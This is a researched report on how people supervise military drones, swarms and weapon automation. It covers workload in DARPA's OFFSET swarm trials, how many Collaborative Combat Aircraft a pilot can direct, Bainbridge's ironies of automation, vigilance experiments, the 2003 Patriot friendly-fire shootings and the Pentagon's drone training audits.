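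The next day, during a network failure, the commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles active at once, and workload generally stayed within the normal range. But simulated vehicles could not block one another's paths, which was a common problem with the real ones. The team's largest deployment had 140 physical vehicles in the launch area and about 50 simulated ones. Two commanders ran it, each responsible for one side of the town.

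#### How the team measured workload

The commander wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter measured noise in the room. Every five seconds, an algorithm used these readings to estimate workload on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 as the threshold for overload. About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the commander to rate workload, stress and fatigue.

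Adams and colleagues found overload in 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or about 3 percent. It occurred in eight of the 12 shifts with data. The share was 16 percent while the visitors watched and the commander tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. Adams told Oregon State University (2024) that overload lasted "just for a few minutes at a time". That can matter a great deal in combat, though here it did not stop the commanders from completing their missions.

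The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. The wireless network had been failing, the team had just restarted the system with 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander was trying to issue orders that did not go through. The size of the swarm did not cause this overload. Later in the same shift, high wind probably brought down several of the older drones, and the commander's workload rose again during the recall of the others.

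The 3 percent figure could be too low or too high. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers could not measure visual workload and instead used an average from a model of a different job, supervising one simulated aircraft. The estimates therefore miss any peaks in visual work, which the researchers expected to be a main source of workload for a swarm commander. Stress also raises heart rate and breathing, which probably made the commanders' physical workload appear higher than it was. The commanders' own workload ratings averaged 33 out of 100, below the algorithm's average of about 47.

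#### The people and plans behind the commander

The swarm's one commander relied on many other people to keep it running. Team members laid out the vehicles before each shift, changed batteries and monitored safety in the field. Another member set up the software that passed orders to the vehicles, and the team leader gave the commander instructions. When an "enemy" had disabled many drones, a person walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to reactivate them.

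The team had also written mission plans in advance and tested them in simulation, so the commander could start dozens of vehicles on their opening moves with a few signals. A typical plan was to survey the buildings, search for an important target and then try to capture it. The commander added new orders as information came in. This resembles ordinary military planning, so it is a reasonable way to use a swarm, but the ratio of one person to 100 vehicles leaves out the planners' work.

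Both commanders had helped develop the system since 2017 and normally spent three to eight hours a week using its interface. One of them still felt "red lined" when the software chose vehicles unreliably and the commander had to pick one by hand for every order. Once, the commander had to launch only simulated drones from a list that also contained real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. At such moments the commander was controlling vehicles individually, and one person can control far fewer vehicles that way.

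The town was also easier to interpret than a real one because printed codes on walls and boxes represented enemies, civilians and clues. DARPA had chosen codes that the robots' cameras could recognise easily, so the commander did not have to judge from a blurred image whether a figure was armed. The exercise is strong evidence that one trained person can direct a large swarm through a prepared mission, but it did not test how many such judgements that person could make.

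*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team in which the commander set the objectives and adjusted the plan, while a separate operator controlled the swarm and reported intelligence to the commander. An engineer looked after the health of the swarm, and a field operations officer could lead a small group of support staff on the ground. An army that copied this arrangement would need fewer operators per vehicle than it does today, but would still need a team to run the swarm.

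### Fighter pilots and Collaborative Combat Aircraft

Fighter pilots cannot give a group of drones their full attention, as OFFSET's commanders could from a building. The US Air Force plans to have them direct Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), jet-powered combat drones that fly with crewed fighters. It has ordered two designs into production, the FQ-42 Vengeance from General Atomics and the FQ-44 Fury from Anduril. According to *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026), the service wants at least 500 by 2032, and the first are expected to enter service around the end of the decade. F-22 pilots are due to be the first to control them from the air.

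The Air Force has not made clear how many drones it expects each person to manage. Trevithick notes that earlier proposals ranged from three per fighter to eight. The higher ratio requires drones that can work alone for much longer. If a pilot can spend half of the time on drones, the basic formula requires each of three drones to work alone for at least five times as long as the pilot takes to instruct it, and each of eight drones for at least 15 times as long. If an order takes 20 seconds, including the time to look at the display and decide, each of three drones must work alone for about 100 seconds, and each of eight for about five minutes, in which a jet at 500 knots covers more than 40 nautical miles.

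Decisions about weapons may keep the interaction from getting much shorter. In July 2026 a prototype Fury, the YFQ-44A, fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target. Air Force Materiel Command's *Air Dominance Combined Test Force* page emphasises that people kept oversight of the weapon's release. If a pilot has to approve each shot, eight armed drones could produce several requests at once, possibly while the pilot is also under attack.

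#### What pilots have done so far

The Air Force and its contractors first practised with an MQ-20, an older jet-powered drone made by General Atomics. A flight over Nevada in October 2025 tested whether an F-22 and the drone could communicate reliably. In February 2026 an F-22 pilot at Edwards Air Force Base gave the MQ-20 orders through a cockpit interface. Alert 5's *GA-ASI’s MQ-20 takes tactical orders from an F-22 pilot* reports that the orders covered tactical manoeuvres, route changes, patrol tasks and what General Atomics called an airborne threat engagement.

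That summer, crewed fighters flew alongside both new CCA designs without controlling them. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, reports that an F-22 pilot controlled one in early October 2026, giving "high-level tactical directives" to a single YFQ-44A. The drone's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. A high fan-out needs this division of work, in which the pilot chooses what the drone should do and the software handles the flying.

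*首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A* (曾, 2026), a report on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, lists the 412th Test Wing and the 422nd Test and Evaluation Squadron among the specialist test units that took part in the October flight. A pilot from an ordinary squadron might take longer to give the same orders or to recognise that the drone had processed one incorrectly.

In November, Shield AI's Hivemind software enabled CCAs in the Air Force's programme to fly in formation for the first time and carry out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range, according to Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*. Drones that can keep formation and divide up a task do not each need separate instructions, so a pilot could treat four of them as one group, much as the OFFSET commanders did.

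#### The warning about overload

On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a conference on military simulation that operators already faced a "massive cognitive load". He wanted controls to make a very complex battle simple for the person in the middle of it, and compared them to a smartphone, which is complicated inside but easy to use. He also warned, Trevithick reports, that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected".

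The fan-out formula accounts poorly for the problem Cropsey warned about. It counts the time a pilot spends helping drones that need attention, but a working drone also sends back sensor data that the pilot may have to interpret. Eight drones that never need help could still overload a pilot with information.

The companies that build the equipment have been more confident. Australian Aviation's *US Air Force demonstrates manned-unmanned teaming capabilities* reports that a Lockheed Martin executive praised the "simple and intuitive interfaces in the cockpit" after an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 with a tablet-like device. The two views may be compatible, because a tablet that is simple to use with one drone may be much less so with eight. Cropsey offered no measurements, but he speaks for the office buying the drones and has little reason to exaggerate their problems.

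### What one or two drones can show about eight

Before a pilot supervises several drones, a flight with one can show that the radio link works, that the software interprets the orders correctly and that the pilot can give them without losing control of the fighter. Engineers can also measure the two numbers in the basic formula, which are how long the pilot spends on each order and how long the drone then performs acceptably.

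A one-drone trial cannot measure queuing delays, because a single drone never waits behind another. It is also a poor test of delays in noticing, since the pilot always knows which drone to look at. Those delays reduced the estimates in Cummings and Mitchell's simulator by 36 to 67 percent. If a one-drone trial produced an estimate of eight and the same reduction applied, the realistic upper limit would be between about three and five. This is only an illustration, because their drones did not cooperate and their participants were not flying a fighter. Cooperation might make the true number higher, while flying a fighter would probably make it lower.

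With two drones, testers could observe when drones first have to wait for the pilot and whether pilots send orders to the wrong aircraft. They could not multiply the results by four to predict performance with eight drones. Eight drones form 28 different pairs that could need help at the same time, compared with one pair when there are only two drones. The pilot also has to remember what each drone was doing before the last interruption. Testers would need to increase the number of drones step by step and look for the point where performance starts to fall.

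Group control could let one pilot supervise more aircraft. If eight drones fly as two formations and each formation responds to a single order, the pilot has two things to supervise. But if a formation breaks up because one drone is damaged, another has lost its link and a third has run out of missiles, the pilot has to manage individual aircraft again, probably in the middle of a fight. A trial in which the formations stay intact would not test whether the pilot can do this.

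Cropsey wants crews to make their mistakes in virtual environments before anyone risks a life, and a simulator is well suited to finding how many drones one pilot can supervise. Researchers can give the same pilots two, four, six and eight drones, then jam a link or simulate a missile attack on the pilot's own fighter. They should measure the pilot's flying and survival as well as what the drones achieve, because a pilot can keep all eight drones busy by neglecting the fighter.

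Real flights are still necessary, since a simulator may leave out the physical strain and faulty equipment that take up a pilot's attention. Trevithick (2026) reported in September, in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, that the Air Force planned to bring its CCAs into a large exercise for the first time. Demonstrations alone have a poor record of settling how many drones a pilot can handle. According to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, Qinetiq had already shown an operator aboard a fast jet controlling several self-organising drones by 2007, yet the Air Force was still working out the number nearly two decades later.

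## Monitoring automation and taking over when it fails

In a study by Cummings and Mitchell, people supervising four simulated drones were often slow to notice that one needed help, even in busy half-hour sessions. People watch poorly when little happens, and planners expect better automation to leave operators with less to do. Predator operators already spent most of their shifts, which lasted up to 12 hours, watching and waiting, according to MIT News.

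### How a quiet shift leads to a late takeover

An operator might, for example, supervise one drone on an automated patrol. The drone keeps its own course and height, so the operator mainly waits for a fault that may not occur for weeks. After a while the operator looks at the display less often, or looks without taking much in. The operator's situation awareness then goes out of date. The operator knows where the drone was and how much fuel it had 20 minutes ago, but not what has changed since. If the autopilot fails, the operator notices late and has to work out what is happening before responding.

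A takeover succeeds only if there is enough time for every step:

Time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time before harm

A more reliable autopilot can make its rare failures harder to survive, because the operator sits through more quiet hours and gets less practice. In an invented example, a fault leaves 90 seconds before the drone is lost. An attentive, well-practiced operator might take 10 seconds to notice, 20 to understand and 15 to act, a total of 45. An operator who has sat through several quiet hours might take 50, 45 and 25, a total of 120, and lose the drone. An alarm could cut the second operator's time to notice to five seconds and the total to 75. That is within the limit but still 30 seconds slower than the attentive operator, because an alarm does not restore awareness of the flight or make up for lost practice.

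Automation bias can make monitoring worse. Operators with this bias check too little, so they follow wrong recommendations or miss problems the automation doesn't report. For example, an operator might dismiss a gauge showing that fuel is falling too fast because the software has raised no warning.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The argument that automation can weaken the person meant to back it up goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial control rooms, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. Operators end up with an arbitrary collection of duties, usually including the hardest one, taking over when the automation cannot cope.

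Taking over when automation fails requires skills that operators have little chance to practise while it is working. Bainbridge described how an experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. An operator who has only monitored for a long time may have become a beginner again, and has trouble telling whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. The first generation of supervisors can rely on what they learned from controlling the process by hand, but their successors never had that experience.

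The operator also needs up-to-date knowledge of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who must act within a minute has no time for this and must decide with very little information.

Bainbridge was just as doubtful that people could monitor automation well. Citing experiments from around 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Automatic alarms are therefore needed to detect problems, but then someone has to notice if the alarms fail. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

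Supervisors also cannot check some decisions as they happen. If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the supervisor can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. But the designer may have automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough.

Automation can even hide a growing fault by compensating for it, which keeps the readings steady until the system can compensate no further. For example, if ice formed on a drone's wings, the autopilot might add power and maintain altitude until the engine reached full power. The operator would then take over an aircraft that could barely fly. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to report unusual adjustments before they reached their limits.

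How well this applies to drones depends on how quickly failures develop. An operator can sometimes shut down a factory process and investigate, but an aircraft has to keep flying. A human supervisor is not an adequate safeguard against failures that develop within seconds. Bainbridge thought such failures required a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the system if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

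Researchers have disputed why attention falls. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, contrast two explanations. The first is that typical laboratory tests use dull displays, which bore people and take away their sense of control. Real workplaces may not have such displays, and if this explanation is right, better design could solve much of the problem. The second is that automation itself encourages the decline by turning an active controller into a monitor, however good the display is. Wohleber et al. cite a simulated drone task that produced a decline, which suggests that the effect is not confined to abstract laboratory displays.

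### Four hours with little to do

Most attention experiments are much shorter than a drone crew's shift. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) describes a four-hour experiment run by Mary Cummings's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Each participant supervised four unmanned vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones. The participant gave tasks to the group, and software assigned each task to a vehicle.

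The researchers deliberately made the mission slow. A vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map, and only one new target became available each hour. The software prompted participants to review its plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group. Participants sat three to a room with snacks, magazines, their phones and an internet connection, while cameras recorded them. Of 39 people tested, 30 produced usable data. Their average age was 23, and 43 percent had military experience.

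The mission required participants to be busy for only 1.9 percent of the time. They were busy for 11.4 percent, because they made extra work by starting new searches, revising plans and editing targets. Busy time hardly differed between the three groups. Participants still spent 44 percent of the session distracted, meaning they were not looking at the mission display at all. They gave it their full attention for 34 percent of the time and divided their attention for the other 22 percent. Full attention declined as the hours passed.

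This inattention did less harm than one might expect from Bainbridge's argument. The participants did better in some respects and worse in others than people in an earlier, busier version of the simulation. Those who paid more attention tended to find and destroy targets more successfully, but the relationship was only marginally significant. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) reports that four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. The second-best participant, who scored only 1 percent below the best, was distracted for almost a third of the session but regularly switched back to the mission for long enough to help the software when necessary.

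The extra work that participants created had mixed effects. Those who interacted more with the system found and destroyed targets better, but their vehicles tracked targets less well. Hart estimated that each additional percentage point of busy time was associated with a drop of about 0.64 percentage points in the time vehicles spent tracking their targets. The tracking software worked best when people monitored it without intervening. A bored supervisor may therefore harm performance by intervening as well as by not paying attention.

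The experiment tested boredom better than it tested takeover, because the planning software was sometimes imperfect but never broke down and left participants to fly four vehicles by hand. Switching attention every few minutes can work when targets move slowly and the software can wait, but it would be much riskier if a vehicle could be lost in 90 seconds. Participants were also free to browse the internet and no lives depended on them, so a military crew might have paid more attention, at least at first.

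### More automation and the cost of failure

The evidence on takeover comes mostly from other laboratory experiments. Human factors researchers expect more automation to improve results while it works and make them worse when it fails. They call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this idea with a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Linda Onnasch, of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

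The original experiments measured different things, so the researchers ranked the versions within each experiment and calculated how closely more automation was associated with a better or worse rank. The correlation runs from −1 to +1, where zero means no consistent relationship.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
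| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in routine work was the clearest result. The reduction in workload was statistically borderline, and two of the 12 experiments found that more automation went with more workload. For situation awareness, five experiments pointed to a loss, four found no difference and two found an improvement. Because the method used ranks, it can show how consistent a pattern is but not how large the effect is in seconds or mistakes.

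The type of task automated also mattered. Software that outlines vehicles on a video helps the operator understand the scene, whereas software that chooses which vehicle to follow also takes over part of the decision. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of support, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after failure fell to −0.90. People who make the choice themselves probably have to keep track of the situation, so they are better prepared when the software stops. The −0.90 figure comes from very few experiments, so its exact size is unreliable.

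The finding is a problem for the roadmaps' long-term goal of having a machine plan and a person approve. A person who approves plans instead of choosing them may lose some of the knowledge needed to reject one.

Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students, and none of the experiments exposed them to automation failures during training. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested experienced operators in a full nuclear power plant simulator. They found no support for the lumberjack effect and concluded that the effect was of little use to designers of complex systems.

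Wickens and colleagues replied that the test had simulated a failure in the wrong component. The automation helped crews carry out procedures on a pressure relief system. In the simulated emergency, a valve in that system stuck but the automation kept working, so crews never had to manage without it. With eight crews in each condition, the study might also have missed a real difference. The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less involved.

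The objection about the valve is strong, although Wickens and colleagues were defending their own model. They also accepted that its relevance to real, complex work was still unsettled. One of the experiments that do not fit the model involved route planning for unmanned aircraft. The laboratory results therefore justify testing how a drone crew copes with failed automation, but they are a weak basis for predicting how badly a trained crew will do.

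Drivers of partly automated cars also have to watch the road and take over when necessary. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the research on these cars as mixed too. Some studies found that automation led to poor levels of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often.

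### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Crews of the US Army's Patriot, a ground-based air defence system, have long done the kind of work that the roadmaps plan for future operators of unmanned vehicles. They supervise software that detects and classifies objects in the sky and can fire missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew.

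John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains that the system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft share the sky with enemy missiles and misidentification is much more likely.

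The Army knew about this weakness early. Studies that Hawley worked on found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, and the first instructions told crews not to use it. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of the engagement. Near misses with friendly aircraft were reported, but no shootdowns. Hawley warned in 1992 that the Army was heading for trouble if it kept relying on automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

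#### The second shooting

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before it fired again. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

Electromagnetic interference then caused the radar to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and the missile destroyed the F-18. The commanders' safeguard depended on a person remembering how automatic mode and launcher readiness worked together, but the director either had not known about the mode or had forgotten it under pressure.

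An Army board later recommended reprimanding the director, reasoning that there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley called this hindsight bias and argued that the crews in both cases had done what the Army had trained them to do.

#### What the inquiry found

The Defense Science Board (2005) investigated Patriot's performance in the war and published a summary of its classified report. Patriot did its main job well, engaging all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But the board found three broad weaknesses behind the shootings of friendly aircraft.

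The first problem was the electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft, which performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The second was that the air defence systems shared so little information that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The third was the way the Army operated Patriot. The process was largely automatic, crews had learned to trust the software, and the arrangement suited a heavy missile attack, which did not happen.

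Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the Iraq war, compared with nine missile engagements. A system that mistakes an aircraft for a missile once in 20,500 sorties is right 99.995 percent of the time, but it would still produce two false targets over the war. Combined with nine correct engagements, those two mistakes would make 18 percent of all engagements wrong, the same rate of friendly fire that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported for Patriot in the war. A crew could therefore have had good reason to question the software's next target even after seeing it work almost perfectly for weeks.

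Skills had also faded in the way Bainbridge predicted. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot's control officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied".

After the war, the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that the Army had trusted the system naively, had not prepared crews to oversee it, and had refused to accept that supervising an almost autonomous weapon is a different job from operating one. He also thought the technology might be the easiest part to fix.

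The Patriot case is strong evidence that an armed force can put people in charge of automation without giving them real control over it. It is weaker evidence about boredom, because even a fully alert crew would have had poor identification data and little contact with other units. The Defense Science Board also cautioned that the data were often too limited to establish exact causes.

The board recommended more operator oversight and control, along with changes to the software, displays and training. But more operator control takes time, and the automatic protocol existed because crews have very little time during a heavy missile attack. The board expected future crews to face missiles and aircraft at once, when they would need both the speed of the automatic protocol and the caution of operator control.

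### What drone mishap figures can show

In 2004, McCauley and Matsangas listed high loss rates among the main problems of small military drones. *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* (Cook and Smallman, 2013) cites a combined rate of 9.31 accidents per 100,000 flying hours for three large US Air Force drones, the Global Hawk, Predator and Reaper, compared with an average of 3.03 for the whole fleet. Accident rates for drones had generally fallen, but these three together still had the highest rate of any category.

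A high accident rate does not show that crews were at fault, since engines and data links also fail. Cook and Smallman cite an analysis of US military drone mishaps from 1994 to 2003 by Anthony Tvaryanas, William Thompson and Stefan Constable, which implicated human causes in most of them. They add that several human factors problems identified in studies from about that time were still present in control stations in 2013.

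Such figures are easy to misread because the same event can be classified as a human failure or an equipment failure. If a pilot misses a warning that the designer hid in a menu, an analyst can record a lapse of attention, a bad display or both. The reprimand proposed for the Patriot director shows how readily investigators blame the last person who could have prevented an accident.

The share of mishaps involving human error can also change for reasons unrelated to crews. If 60 of 100 mishaps involve human error and 40 are purely mechanical, the human share is 60 percent. If engineers then halve the mechanical failures, that share rises to 75 percent, although crews make no more mistakes than before. A high percentage can therefore result from more reliable equipment. An analyst also cannot use it to judge whether automation would help without knowing what the crew was doing and how much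 of the flight was automated.

Mishap records leave out the occasions when a person noticed a fault and saved the aircraft. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reappraisal of Bainbridge's work, criticises the field for treating variation in how people perform as a liability to eliminate or control. It calls this variation an indispensable asset, without which few of the usual human factors solutions would work. A service that counts only its drone crews' errors may underestimate what it would lose by removing the crews. To find out, it would also have to collect reports of successful interventions, which investigators have less reason to examine.

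### Displays that show intent and confidence

The Pentagon's 2017 roadmap called for cues that make automation easier to follow. One such cue would show operators how confident the machine is in its advice. Mark Draper of the Air Force Research Laboratory called this "machine self-confidence" at a workshop on drones and human-automation interaction, recorded in the National Academies' *DoD R&D Efforts in Ground-Control Systems* (2018). An operator given a recommendation would want to know whether the machine rates it as a good solution, whether the machine had all the information it needed, and whether any of that information was badly out of date.

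The last two points matter because software can report high confidence and still be wrong. A planner might rate a route as 95 percent safe using a threat map that is three hours old. Displaying only the percentage would encourage the operator to accept the route. Adding the map's age would give the operator a reason to check. Patriot is a harder case because, when interference created a false missile track, a confidence display would have helped only if the software could detect that the track was doubtful.

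In 2018 this was still a research aim. Draper's group had funded exploratory work and some workshops, but he presented no trial in which a confidence display had improved an operator's decisions. He was also still asking how autonomy could support decisions without biasing them. His group was studying how the order of steps in a decision can influence the result, an effect that designers might be able to correct by presenting information differently.

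Other evidence suggests caution. Onnasch's meta-analysis found no sign that the type of display affected how much performance suffered when automation failed, although it included too few experiments to rule out a benefit. Bainbridge described a study by Arye Ephrath in which computer assistance made overall performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer's version added to their work. An on-screen explanation can have the same effect if the operator has no time to read it.

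Bainbridge also pointed out that a person can follow a computer's reasoning only if the computer uses methods and criteria the person understands and works at a pace the person can keep up with. The designer may have to give up some speed or efficiency for this, which might be acceptable for planning a surveillance route but not for intercepting a missile.

Cook and Smallman interviewed 27 experts on unmanned systems to learn what users need from displays. The interviews indicated that existing displays and tools were inadequate for current tasks, let alone for supervising several missions. These findings were useful for deciding what to build, but expert opinion cannot establish whether the resulting display would help operators catch more failures. They also warned against using software to monitor other software, since the operator would then have one more system to watch.

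### Adjustable autonomy

The Pentagon and the UK Ministry of Defence have proposed letting control shift between the operator and the machine during a mission. This could, in principle, keep operators involved during quiet periods and relieve them during busy ones.

Trials give some support for more automation in busy periods. The Army Research Laboratory tested RoboLeader, a software agent that planned routes for a simulated convoy while participants looked for targets and tried to keep track of the situation. Higher levels of autonomy improved performance and reduced workload. But the effects differed with people's spatial ability, and participants with low ability improved as autonomy increased, so a single setting may not suit everyone. The trial compared levels of autonomy but did not test whether people can safely move between them during a task.

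At the National Academies workshop, Chris Miller, a human factors researcher, said studies had shown benefits from letting drone operators interact with automation at several levels, from a whole group down to a single aircraft. The approach has limits with swarms, because the operator usually cannot address robots individually.

Every change in the level of automation can also cause confusion about who is doing what. Patriot commanders improvised a form of adjustable autonomy when they put the launchers on standby, and the crew destroyed the F-18 while bringing them back to ready. A safer design would have made "ready" and "fire" separate steps in every mode, or at least shown the crew that making a launcher ready would cause it to fire. Hawley complained more broadly that automatic mode was almost all or nothing and gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement.

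The meta-analysis suggests that if a failure would be serious, the operator should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions, even when software could do both. This makes routine performance slower or less accurate, since that is where automation helped most. Operators can also intervene too much, which made the automated tracking worse in MIT's four-hour experiment. Giving them more to do is useful only if the work contributes to the mission.

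### Cues from workload monitoring

The last remedy is a control station that monitors the operator and offers help or a reminder when needed. In 2018, Draper listed sensing an operator's state among the topics for further research. *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2019) used eye tracking and measures of task performance to compare a conventional station with one designed to reduce the workload of people supervising several drones. The new station added four functions at once, so a simple comparison between the two stations cannot show how much any single function contributed.

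Overload is easier to detect than inattention. In DARPA's swarm exercises, sensors on the commander's body could estimate when workload was high, though with gaps and errors. A low reading is more ambiguous, because a calm operator who is following the mission may look the same as a bored one who has stopped. The MIT participants mostly spent between about 8 and 15 percent of their time working with the system, but the time they spent distracted ranged from 7 to 79 percent. A monitor that counted only clicks and commands would have missed most of that difference.

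The station could use eye tracking to detect when an operator is looking elsewhere and then sound a prompt. But people can look at a display without taking it in, and they learn to ignore prompts that come too often. Staging extra failures to keep operators alert is also risky. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake because operators would stop trusting the system.

The second-best performer's results in the MIT experiment suggest a more modest approach, in which the station prompts the operator to check the mission at intervals and allows some rest in between. Mastracchio and colleagues called for research into how often people should switch their attention and for how long. The answer depends on how quickly a fault becomes dangerous. If an operator checks every ten minutes and faults occur at random, a fault without an alarm will go unnoticed for five minutes on average and sometimes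 for nearly ten. That may be tolerable for a drone circling over an empty sea, but a Patriot crew with an incoming track has to decide in far less time.

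## Training and careers for operators

Operators who watch automation for months without a failure get little practice at handling one, so the armed forces have to provide that practice through training. In its FY2011-2036 roadmap, the Department of Defense wrote that even the most advanced machine adds no fighting capability if its operators, maintainers and support staff lack proper training. It described its unmanned-systems training at the time as "very much a work in progress".

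### The training strategy that never appeared

Training had fallen behind because the Pentagon bought drones so quickly. It had fewer than 50 in 2000 but more than 6,800 by the end of 2009, according to SpaceNews. In March 2010, GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2010), an audit also known as GAO-10-331, recommended a Pentagon-wide training strategy with milestones and costs. The auditors wanted it to deal with four problems:

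- restrictions on airspace, and competition for it
- too few opportunities for Army ground units and Air Force drone crews to train together
- poor use of the available aircraft in exercises
- simulators that needed upgrading

In 2011 the Department of Defense promised a "UAS Training Roadmap" as a companion to its main roadmap, and in the meantime published a timeline that it labelled notional. The department considered the matter urgent because Air Force crews did most of their routine training on real missions over Iraq and Afghanistan, which left them little chance to practise with ground troops before those troops deployed. It also warned that once the wars wound down, crews would lose what they had learned in combat unless the services built a peacetime system to preserve it.

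The services already shared some training. Army and Marine Corps operators of the Shadow, a mid-sized reconnaissance drone, took the same course at Fort Huachuca in Arizona. The Navy did not fly the Shadow, but when the forces ran short of crews, sailors trained on the same equipment and deployed with it successfully. However, the joint centre that had written common qualification standards was due to close in June 2011 and pass its tasks to other offices.

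The Department of Defense's FY2013 roadmap again had a chapter on training, this time focused on the peacetime mix of live flying, simulators and computer-generated exercises, and on reducing its cost. The FY2017 roadmap had no training chapter, although the department expected training to overcome the problems of human-machine teaming.

The promised strategy never went beyond a draft. The Pentagon asked RAND to study the subject in October 2013 and later to write the strategy, which RAND had done by October 2016. Officials revised the draft, had a team review it in 2018, and said that September that they did not plan a new strategy. In March 2025 the Pentagon told GAO that it no longer agreed with a related 2015 recommendation to explain in the strategy how the services should coordinate their pilot training. It said that the law makes each service responsible for its own training and that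 unmanned systems had become too varied for a single strategy.

GAO rejected both reasons. It noted that the Pentagon's 2024 Arctic strategy discusses training across the department, and that the Pentagon could issue several documents if one was not enough. The argument about variety has some merit, since the pilot of a hand-launched quadcopter and the crew of a Reaper need very different courses. But the four problems from 2010 affect many kinds of drone, and the services compete for some of the same airspace.

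#### What auditors found in the units

In its 2015 audit, GAO found that many drone pilots were not completing the training the services required. An Army review showed that most pilots in certain units had not finished fundamental tasks in fiscal 2014. The Army did not know how widespread the problem was, because its unit status reports did not cover drone pilots' training. In seven Air Force units, an average of 35 percent of pilots had completed the training for all their required missions. The seven units were not a representative sample, but pilots in every Air Force focus group blamed the shortage of pilots for their lack of training.

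Instructors were scarce too. The Air Force had filled only 63 percent of the planned posts in its drone training squadrons at Holloman Air Force Base. This shortage limited the number of new pilots, which left units too busy to train the pilots they had. The Army found more instructors by lowering the entry standards for its instructor course. From fiscal 2013 to February 2015, it waived at least one prerequisite, such as a minimum number of flying hours, for about 40 percent of the pilots on the course.

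The Army later corrected much of this without a Pentagon-wide strategy. It began discussing the readiness of drone units at monthly meetings in 2016, and by fiscal 2022 it was granting waivers to only about 4 percent of students on the instructor course. The lack of a strategy is therefore poor evidence that each service trained its operators badly. It mattered more for problems that no service could solve alone, such as giving Air Force crews time to train with Army ground units.

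### What a supervisor has to learn

A remote pilot has to learn to steer, land and point a camera using pictures on a screen. A supervisor may do little of this but has to know much more about how the software behaves.

To know a machine's limits, an operator must know where it fails as well as how often. Suppose recognition software finds 95 percent of vehicles on open ground but only 60 percent under trees. A trainee told it is "about 85 percent accurate" will trust it too much in a forest and perhaps too little in a desert. An instructor could teach the difference by having trainees predict before each run whether the software will succeed, then showing them the result. Over many runs, the instructor could also see whether a trainee had developed calibrated trust.

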